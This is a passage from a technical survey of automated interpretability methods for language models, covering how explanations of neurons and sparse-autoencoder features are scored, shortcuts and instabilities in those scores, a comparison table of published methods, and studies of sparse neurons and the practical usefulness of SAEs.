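Most of the failures come from rare concepts. If a neuron is active on one input in 1,000 and its explanation fits perfectly, doubling the number of positive labels adds false positives on about 0.1% of the other inputs. Balanced accuracy then falls by 0.0005, from 1 to 0.9995, which is less than the drop of 0.001 that Oikarinen and colleagues required. F1, by contrast, falls from 1 to 0.67.

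The results also apply to generated text. A language model can write texts that fit an explanation, but all the other fitting texts in the corpus remain unlabelled. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, such tests therefore favour explanations that are too narrow.

The table may understate how well Bricken and colleagues' test works, because their test also included the feature's usual tokens in other contexts. The extra labels here are on random inputs, which are easier to tell apart. Plain correlation did best, but it needs a sample large enough to include a rare feature's activations, which is why OpenAI added top-activating excerpts.

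### Four scores for one explanation

If each measure misses something, one solution is to report several. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give every explanation four scores:

- Clarity: whether generated texts that fit the explanation activate the feature more than random natural texts do.
- Responsiveness: whether natural texts that contain the concept activate the feature more than those that don't.
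- Purity: whether the feature's strong activations are limited to the concept.
- Faithfulness: whether changing the feature's activation makes the target model write about the concept.

The first two use the AUC on a different scale:

$$G = |2\,\mathrm{AUC} - 1|$$

A clarity of 0.8 corresponds to an AUC of either 0.9 or 0.1, because a feature that is less active on the concept can score as high as one that is more active.

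Puri and colleagues compared 1,000 neurons with 1,000 SAE features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using explanations they had generated in the same way for both.

| Features | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

Neurons score higher on generated text and SAE features score higher on natural text, which may partly explain why neurons did better in PRISM's benchmark and SAE features did better in EleutherAI's. For example, one SAE feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation was only "belt". Generated sentences about belts barely activate it, while the natural texts that activate it mention a belt. The faithfulness scores of neurons and SAE features are not comparable, because Puri and colleagues multiplied each neuron's current activation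 but set each SAE feature to multiples of its highest activation.

A high simulation score did not guarantee high scores on the other measures. In a sample of 1,000 of Transluce's neuron explanations, the 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest, and worse purity. Puri and colleagues' own explanations had better purity, but the researchers had used FADE to refine their prompts.

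Scores here also depend on which model assigns them. GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o mini each rated the same set of texts as unrelated, partly related or clearly related to the concept. GPT-4o mini agreed on 93% of the 243,000 texts that GPT-4o had rated unrelated. The two models disagreed on the other 16,000 or so, which is roughly the number of texts they both rated clearly related.

### Models that have learned nothing

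An explanation can be accurate even if the feature has nothing to do with what the target model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the same models before training, and copies with the trained weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to explain 100 features from each SAE and score the explanations.

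The fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model but were further apart in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that tokens no longer had consistent representations. Scores then fell to near chance.

The control suggests that random models score so well because they still turn the same word into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can find a direction for that word. In one untrained model, one SAE feature was active on "trainers" and another on "papers". Such features are easy to explain, and the explanations can be correct.

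To measure how far a feature depends on single words, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activations over tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. The entropy is 0 if all the activation falls on "papers" and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight tokens. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models and was generally lower in the random ones. Only the trained models had features with both high entropy and high explanation scores.

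Heap and colleagues' result is about average scores and covers only one family of target models. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Their baseline also differs from the one in *Jumping Ahead*, where Rajamanoharan and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the target model and scores fell sharply.

### Right answers without the explanation

A scorer might also do well without using the explanation. Chen looked for such shortcuts in the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores for GPT-2 small, where each excerpt is 17 tokens long. In 91% of the activating excerpts, the strongest activation is on the middle token. That token is therefore nearly always marked in activating excerpts and almost never in the others.

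Chen tried a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token has a marker. Over 1,001 scoring runs, its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations. Neuronpedia had not stored the markers, so Chen reconstructed them from the code and had to infer which version of the code had produced them. If the markers in inactive excerpts were in random positions, the rule would score 0.880. A rule that only counts markers, and so does not depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

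OpenAI's simulation test has a different weakness, which is that a prediction can get a positive score without identifying which tokens in an excerpt are active. Suppose the test uses five top excerpts and five random ones, each 64 tokens long, and a neuron has an activation of 8 on four tokens in each top excerpt and 0 on all other tokens. Predicting 1 for every token in the top excerpts and 0 for every token in the random ones gives a correlation of 0.18. On 400 real neurons from GPT-2 XL, Chen's version of this rule averaged 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160.

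This means that a simulator can get a fairly good score by recognising the right kind of excerpt, even if it can't predict which words activate the neuron. It is not evidence that GPT-4 used the shortcut, because GPT-4 was not told which excerpts were the top ones.

Chen then built a fairer simulation test from 64-token excerpts of natural text, with the strongest activation at a random position. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, scored 0.331 with the correct explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019. Most of Jev's score came from predictions within excerpts. Both models were clearly using the explanations, so the shortcuts are a flaw in particular tests, not in simulation generally.

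The shortcuts may affect the size of scores more than the ranking of features. Jev's average was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's excerpts and 0.331 on the natural ones, though the two sets also differed in length and composition. The rankings of 49 features from the two sets had a correlation of 0.73. This result did not meet the criterion Chen had set in advance for a harmful effect on the ranking. But with one scorer and 49 features, the study could have missed a partial reordering.

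Chen also found a simpler problem in Delphi, EleutherAI's library. Its code draws exemplars and test excerpts with the same random seed, so 10 of each feature's 50 test excerpts were also exemplars. Scores from this code are not fully held-out results.

### Scoring features without explanations

All these scores depend on the quality of both the explanation and the feature. Paulo and Belrose separated the two with a test that uses no explanation. The scorer receives four excerpts that activate an SAE feature and one "intruder" that does not, and has to find the intruder. The four activating excerpts come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so the test can also cover weak activations. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

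The target model was SmolLM2, which has 135 million parameters. The two researchers found the intruder in 65% of cases across 56 features, and in 78% when the activations were strongest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. This is higher than the 0.69 correlation between fuzzing scores and human ratings, but people and models did not do exactly the same task in the fuzzing study.

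A version that uses less compute replaces the large language model with a 22-million-parameter embedding model, which checks whether activating excerpts are more similar to one another than to inactive ones. It worked less well. Its scores were mostly close to chance and had a correlation of only 0.48 with human accuracy, probably because the embedding model compares whole passages and gives little weight to the active token.

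Intruder detection may also have a shortcut. Markers surround the active tokens in the other excerpts but random tokens in the intruder, so a scorer might find the intruder because its markers look arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose do not report a control for this.

Intruder detection can't show which of two explanations of the same feature is better, but it is useful alongside a test that can. If a feature scores well on intruder detection but its explanation scores badly, the explainer model is probably the problem. If both scores are low, a better explainer model may not help.

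### What a score can still rank

Using the same target model, texts and scorer removes most of the differences described so far. When two explanations of the same feature are tested this way, a better score is evidence that an explanation is more accurate, at least for the kind of error the test can detect. Comparisons within a study, such as EleutherAI's tests of different exemplars, are therefore safer than comparisons between studies.

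But one set of texts may not be enough. Besides rewording explanations, van der Ben and colleagues varied the corpus, the sample of activating examples and the explainer model. They used Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout. The table again gives the share of variation in scores that came from stable differences between features.

| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus |
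|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Sample of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Explainer model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

With a new sample from the same corpus, the ten best features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict, on both scores. A researcher who chooses the top features for steering after one run may be relying largely on luck. Chen's ranking was more stable, which gives some reason for optimism, but it used a different target model and scorer.

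Averages over many features are steadier. Across four corpora, Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69. Sampling alone is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 0.2 between neurons and SAE features, like the one EleutherAI found in Llama. Differences between SAE designs are much smaller, and in van der Ben and colleagues' study they often reversed from one score to another.

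A standard benchmark makes such comparisons easier. SAEBench, released by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues for comparing SAEs, combines detection with tests of how useful the features are in practical tasks. Chen found that it also centres its excerpts on the strongest activation, but it shows them without markers, so the scorer can't use the marker shortcuts. Even with a shared benchmark, researchers still have to repeat the tests on new samples if the differences between SAEs are small.

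Other faults need their own controls:

| Fault | Control | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations that are too broad score well | Add inactive texts that resemble the active ones | Some similar texts also activate the feature, so researchers must remove them |
| Explanations miss a second meaning | Test on activating texts from all activation levels | Very weak activations may not matter to the target model |
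| The layout of the test gives away the answer | Cut texts at random positions, use the same marker patterns for both kinds of text, and try shuffled explanations | Chen proposed the matched markers but did not test them |
| Features only track single words | Compare with a randomised target model and measure entropy | A feature for one word can still be useful |
| The scorer misapplies explanations | Repeat the test with another scorer and with people | Human ratings are slow and cover few features |
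| Explanations say nothing about effects | Steer with the feature and score the output | Strong steering may not reflect the feature's normal role |

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that every study report its corpus, how it chose examples, the number of samples, the explainer model and at least one measure of stability. They did not vary the scorer and leave it off their list, but studies should report it too, because the scores of Transluce's explanations depended heavily on the simulator.

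## Target models, explainer models and feature types side by side

Two published lists compare these methods. The appendix of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* lists each method's target model and feature type, and the survey that Feldhus and Kopf published in November 2025 also lists the explainer model. The table below corrects both lists and extends them to 2026. In the last column, "released" means that outsiders can browse or download a whole set of explanations, and "examples" means that the publication includes some explanations.

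| Method | Date | Target model | Explainer model | Feature type | Main score | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Explain | May 2023 | GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 | Neurons | Simulation | Released |
| SASC | May 2023 | BERT | GPT-3 | Transformer factors | Activation gap on generated text | Examples |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Sept 2023 | Pythia-70M | GPT-4 | SAE features | Simulation | Examples |
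| Bricken and colleagues | Oct 2023 | One-layer transformer | Claude 2 | SAE features, neurons | Rank correlation | Released |
| Templeton and colleagues | May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | SAE features, neurons | Predicted activations; specificity, 0 to 3 | Examples |
| Gao and colleagues | June 2024 | GPT-2 small, GPT-4 | None (word patterns) | SAE features | Precision and recall | Examples |
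| *Jumping Ahead* and Gemma Scope | July–Aug 2024 | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | Gemini Flash, for a sample | SAE features | Simulation | Released by Neuronpedia |
| Self-explanation | 2024 | Gemma 2B | Gemma 2B | SAE features | Agreement with Neuronpedia | Examples |
| Goodfire's preview | Sept 2024 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Claude | SAE features | Choice among distractors | Withdrawn |
| *Llama Scope* | Oct 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o, for a sample | SAE features | Rating, 1 to 5 | Released by Neuronpedia |
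| EleutherAI | Oct 2024 | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | SAE features, neurons | Detection, fuzzing | Released |
| Transluce | Oct 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | Neurons | Simulation | Released |
| McGrath and colleagues | Dec 2024 | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Not disclosed | SAE features | None published | Withdrawn; Neuronpedia has its own |
| Output-centric | Jan 2025 | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-2 small; Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for neurons | GPT-4o-mini | SAE features, neurons | Input and output tests | Released |
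| PRISM | June 2025 | GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for neurons; GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 for SAE features | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Neurons, SAE features | AUC on generated text | Examples |
| Trained explainers | 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and others | SAE features | Match with Neuronpedia; simulation | Examples |
| Activation oracles | 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3 8B, Claude Haiku 3.5 | Fine-tuned copies of the targets | Whole activations; SAE features in one trial | Correct answers | Examples |
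| SAGE | 2025 | gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 2 2B | GPT-5, as an agent | SAE features | Generative accuracy; simulation | Examples |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | 2025 or later | Gemma 2 2B | Claude Haiku 4.5, as an agent | SAE features | Detection, fuzzing, embedding | Examples |
| DAFI | 2026 | Gemma 2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as an agent | SAE features | Input score | Examples |

Most of the corrections concern the feature type. SASC explained directions from a dictionary, not neurons. EleutherAI's study scored neurons as well as SAE features, but both lists mention only the SAE features. The output-centric study used neurons only from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but Feldhus and Kopf list neurons from three target models. Their survey also doesn't distinguish the Instruct model from the base model of the same size.

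The other errors are smaller. PRISM's list includes "Llama 3.1 7B", which doesn't exist; the model is Llama 3.1 8B. Transluce's explainer was a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, not the standard one. The survey classifies EleutherAI's surprisal score as a test of a feature's effect on the output, but the score only measures whether an explanation helps another model predict text, without changing the feature. Neither list has a row for Claude 3 Sonnet.

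### Mostly small and open targets

Most of the target models have between 70 million and 9 billion parameters, and nearly all have publicly available weights. Researchers need a model's internal activations to explain its features, but companies that sell access to a model usually provide only its text. The closed models are GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which their own developers studied, and Claude Haiku 3.5, which has an activation oracle. Claude 3 Sonnet is the only closed model in the table with a substantial set of written explanations for its SAE features, since Gao and colleagues, who studied GPT-4, mostly tested word patterns.

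The same target models recur because they already have SAEs or published explanations. Gemma 2 models appear in eight rows, and Llama 3.1 8B or its chat version appears in six. A result that several of these studies share may therefore apply only to these two model families.

Only a few studies varied the size of the target model while keeping the explainer model the same. OpenAI found much lower scores for the neurons of larger models, but those models were deeper as well as wider. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) kept the depth at five layers and varied only the number of neurons per layer. GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation for each neuron, then used it to classify 20 held-out texts, half of which activated the neuron.

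| Neurons per layer | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |

The wider models in *Sparse Transformer* scored higher, so width is probably not why neurons in OpenAI's larger target models were harder to explain. Depth is a more likely cause, since scores in GPT-2 XL fell from layer to layer. But the models in *Sparse Transformer* are tiny and trained only on children's stories, so the result may not apply to larger models trained on more varied text.

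For SAE features, the target model's size is usually confounded with differences between SAEs. The output-centric study covered three target models of different sizes, but a different group built the SAEs for each, using different designs and training data. Its scores therefore can't show whether features of larger models are harder to explain.

### Stronger explainer models

The explainer model is usually much stronger than its target. GPT-4 explained GPT-2 XL, and GPT-5 explained models with at most about 20 billion parameters. The exceptions are the models that explain themselves, with or without fine-tuning. The master table alone can't show how much a stronger explainer helps, because the target and the test change from row to row. These comparisons changed the explainer and kept the target and the test the same:

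| Study | Explainer models | Test | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | LLaMA-2 13B, GPT-3 | Known answers | 87%, 88% |
| Lee and colleagues, OpenAI's prompt | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Simulation | 0.096, 0.121 |
| Lee and colleagues, shorter prompt | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Simulation | 0.125, 0.124 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B | Detection | 0.70, 0.74 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Simulation | 0.29, 0.30 |
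| *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, both fine-tuned | Simulation | 0.45, 0.45 |

The gains from stronger explainer models are small. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 disappeared with a better prompt. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, increasing the explainer's size from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 0.04 to the detection score, while switching from neurons to SAE features in the same layers added 0.26. The last row is a less direct test of explainer strength, because Llama 3.1 8B was explaining its own features and had the advantage of matching activations.

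Explainer models probably do have a minimum useful size, though. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports in a footnote that smaller models wrote poor or generic explanations, but gives no figures. PRISM's task is also harder than most, since each prompt contains 20 excerpts of 512 tokens.

Average scores can also hide what an explainer model tends to miss. Feldhus and Kopf ask whether these models favour simple explanations, such as city names, over relations such as subject-verb agreement. If so, two explainers with the same average score could fail on different features, and an explainer that shares the scorer's bias could look better than it is.

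### Neurons and SAE features in the same model

In PRISM's benchmark, neurons were easier to explain than SAE features, but the two came from different target models. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison for factual knowledge by taking both from the same target model, either Gemma 2 2B or 9B. They ran facts from the ParaRel dataset through each model and selected the SAE features and neurons most involved in each fact. GPT-4o-mini then predicted their activations, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and true values, as in OpenAI's method.

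SAE features from the residual stream scored about 0.6 on average, roughly four times as much as neurons. This ratio exaggerates the difference because one fact can involve 20 or more neurons but usually fewer SAE features. The average for neurons therefore includes more that are only weakly involved. When Chen and colleagues ranked both by activation and scored them one at a time, the top SAE features reached about 0.7 and the top neurons stayed below 0.4.

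Chen and colleagues name Gemma Scope as the source of their SAEs but report 36,864 features per SAE, which is not one of Gemma Scope's sizes. The reason for the mismatch is unclear.

The table also includes the earlier studies that scored both kinds of feature in the same target model and published the scores. For Paulo and colleagues, it lists scores for the 32 most active neurons per token and for the SAE for the feed-forward layers.

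| Study | Target model | Score | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | Human rating, out of 14 | 0 | 12 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Detection | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Correlation | about 0.15 | about 0.6 |
| Puri and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Responsiveness, on natural text | 0.74 | 0.78 |
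| Puri and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Clarity, on generated text | 0.67 | 0.57 |

SAE features lead on every score except clarity, which, like PRISM's scores, relies on generated text. On natural text, the evidence favours SAE features in four quite different target models, and the first three studies used three different explainer models. The size of the lead varies too much to give a single figure.

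### Neurons trained to be sparse

The difference between neurons and SAE features may come less from what they are than from how they were trained. An SAE learns under pressure to use few features at a time, and an ordinary feed-forward layer does not. Korznikov and colleagues applied that pressure to the neurons themselves. In their Sparse Transformer, each feed-forward layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big)$$

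TopK works as it does in a TopK SAE, keeping the eight largest of the 8,192 activations. But here the sparse layer is part of the language model from the start of training, so there is no reconstruction step to introduce error.

These neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.667 for a model of the same width without TopK. Both models had the same explainer model, training text and test, so the difference is good evidence that sparsity raised the score. The researchers inspected 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand and found a specific meaning for each, such as loud noises, verbs of planning, or the moral at the end of a story.

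When Paulo and colleagues counted only the most active neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, they found that imposing sparsity after training does much less than imposing it during training. A model apparently has to train with the restriction before its neurons specialise.

The cost is size. The ordinary model that predicts text as well as the Sparse Transformer has 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many. Across 35 models with different widths and sparsity levels, Korznikov and colleagues fitted the prediction loss as

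$$L(M,K) = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}\,K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the layer's width as a multiple of the residual stream's and $K$ is the number of active neurons. Reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by a factor of $8^{0.015}$. To cancel that out, $M$ has to grow by $8^{0.015/0.038}$, or about 2.3 times. This is cheap if the formula holds for larger models, but the researchers tested it only on five-layer ones.

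They also deliberately made polysemantic neurons by training an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, which has eight times as many. Each sparse neuron's activity was spread mostly over about 20 neurons in the smaller layer, and each neuron in the smaller layer combined about 150 sparse ones. One of these combined neurons responded to body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon". This supports the superposition account on real, if simple, text, whereas the 2022 experiment used invented data.

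*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2026) sets most of a model's weights to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Its results show a trade-off between capability and interpretability.

Ordinary models may be moving towards sparser neurons anyway. Arora and colleagues cite mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feed-forward sublayers on each token, but Korznikov and colleagues reply that the neurons in those sublayers are still polysemantic. *Sparse Transformer* reports explanation scores only for neurons, so it does not show whether sparse neurons are easier to explain than the SAE features of an ordinary model.

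### Easy to explain and useful

Researchers can rarely check whether the target model uses a direction that is easy to explain, because they don't know which directions an ordinary model uses. They do know the directions in the Sparse Transformer, because the output of each feed-forward layer is a sum of eight known vectors, one per active neuron.

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on these outputs and gave it the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. If the SAE had found the neurons' vectors, each vector would have had a cosine similarity of 1 with some SAE feature, but the average was 0.465. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. Even under ideal conditions, the SAE mostly found other directions that rebuild the output well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered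 only 9% of the known features in a separate test on synthetic data.

An SAE could be useful in practice even if its directions are not the model's own. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by using SAEs to detect harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training examples. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations with labelled examples. Partly because of this result, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

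*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a similar outcome. Probes that used SAE features sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes did not consistently improve results. Simple methods without SAEs also did about as well at finding mislabelled data and misleading correlations, two uses for which SAEs had seemed promising.

The two results are evidence against the assumption that features that are easy to explain must also be better for practical tasks, but neither is about explanations. A probe for harmful intent needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. Explained features could help a researcher who doesn't know, and a classification test doesn't measure that benefit.

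Chen and colleagues found that SAE features worked better than neurons for erasing facts from a model. They taught Gemma models 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's social security number, each phrased in six ways. They then tried to erase the facts by setting feed-forward weights to zero, using either neurons or SAE features to choose the weights.

| Measure | Neurons | SAE features |
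|---|---|---|
| Private facts erased | about 0.65 | about 0.8 |
| Still erased when the question is reworded | about 0.25 | about 0.7 |
| Unrelated questions still answered correctly | about 0.2 | about 0.7 |

The neuron method removes all of a neuron's outgoing weights, while the SAE method removes only selected ones. Some of the neuron method's damage to unrelated answers may come from removing all the weights rather than from the choice of neurons.

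Chen and colleagues also found that removing the top SAE feature from the residual stream lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 60%, roughly three times the effect of removing a neuron. But they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, so the SAE's errors may account for part of the drop. The residual stream also contains the output of all earlier layers, while a neuron contributes to the output of only one.

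Groups of neurons can do as well as groups of SAE features. Arora and colleagues, in Transluce's later work, looked for the smallest set of parts that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "the parents". They kept the chosen parts at their real activations, set all the others to their averages, and measured

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

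Here $m$ is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. $M$ is the full model, $C$ keeps only the chosen parts, and $\varnothing$ keeps none. If $m$ is 4.2 for the full model, 4.0 for the chosen parts and 0.2 for averages alone, faithfulness is (4.0 − 0.2)/(4.2 − 0.2), or 0.95.

A set of about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, matching a set of SAE features from *Llama Scope* of about the same size. Earlier studies had found neurons far worse, partly because they used the coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output, after the second matrix multiplication. Those coordinates mix many neurons, and sets of them had to be about 100 times as large. The rest of the improvement came from a better way of estimating how much each neuron matters.

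Arora and colleagues used Transluce's explanations on a second task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. One neuron in layer 23 has the explanation "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". By varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state (for Dallas, from "Austin" to "Texas") in most of the 50 questions.

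The explanation helped the researchers find an important neuron, but they had to change its activation to learn that it helps the model get from the state to its capital. They removed 12 neurons from all the sets by hand, and say a reasonably complete set is still too large for a person to interpret easily.
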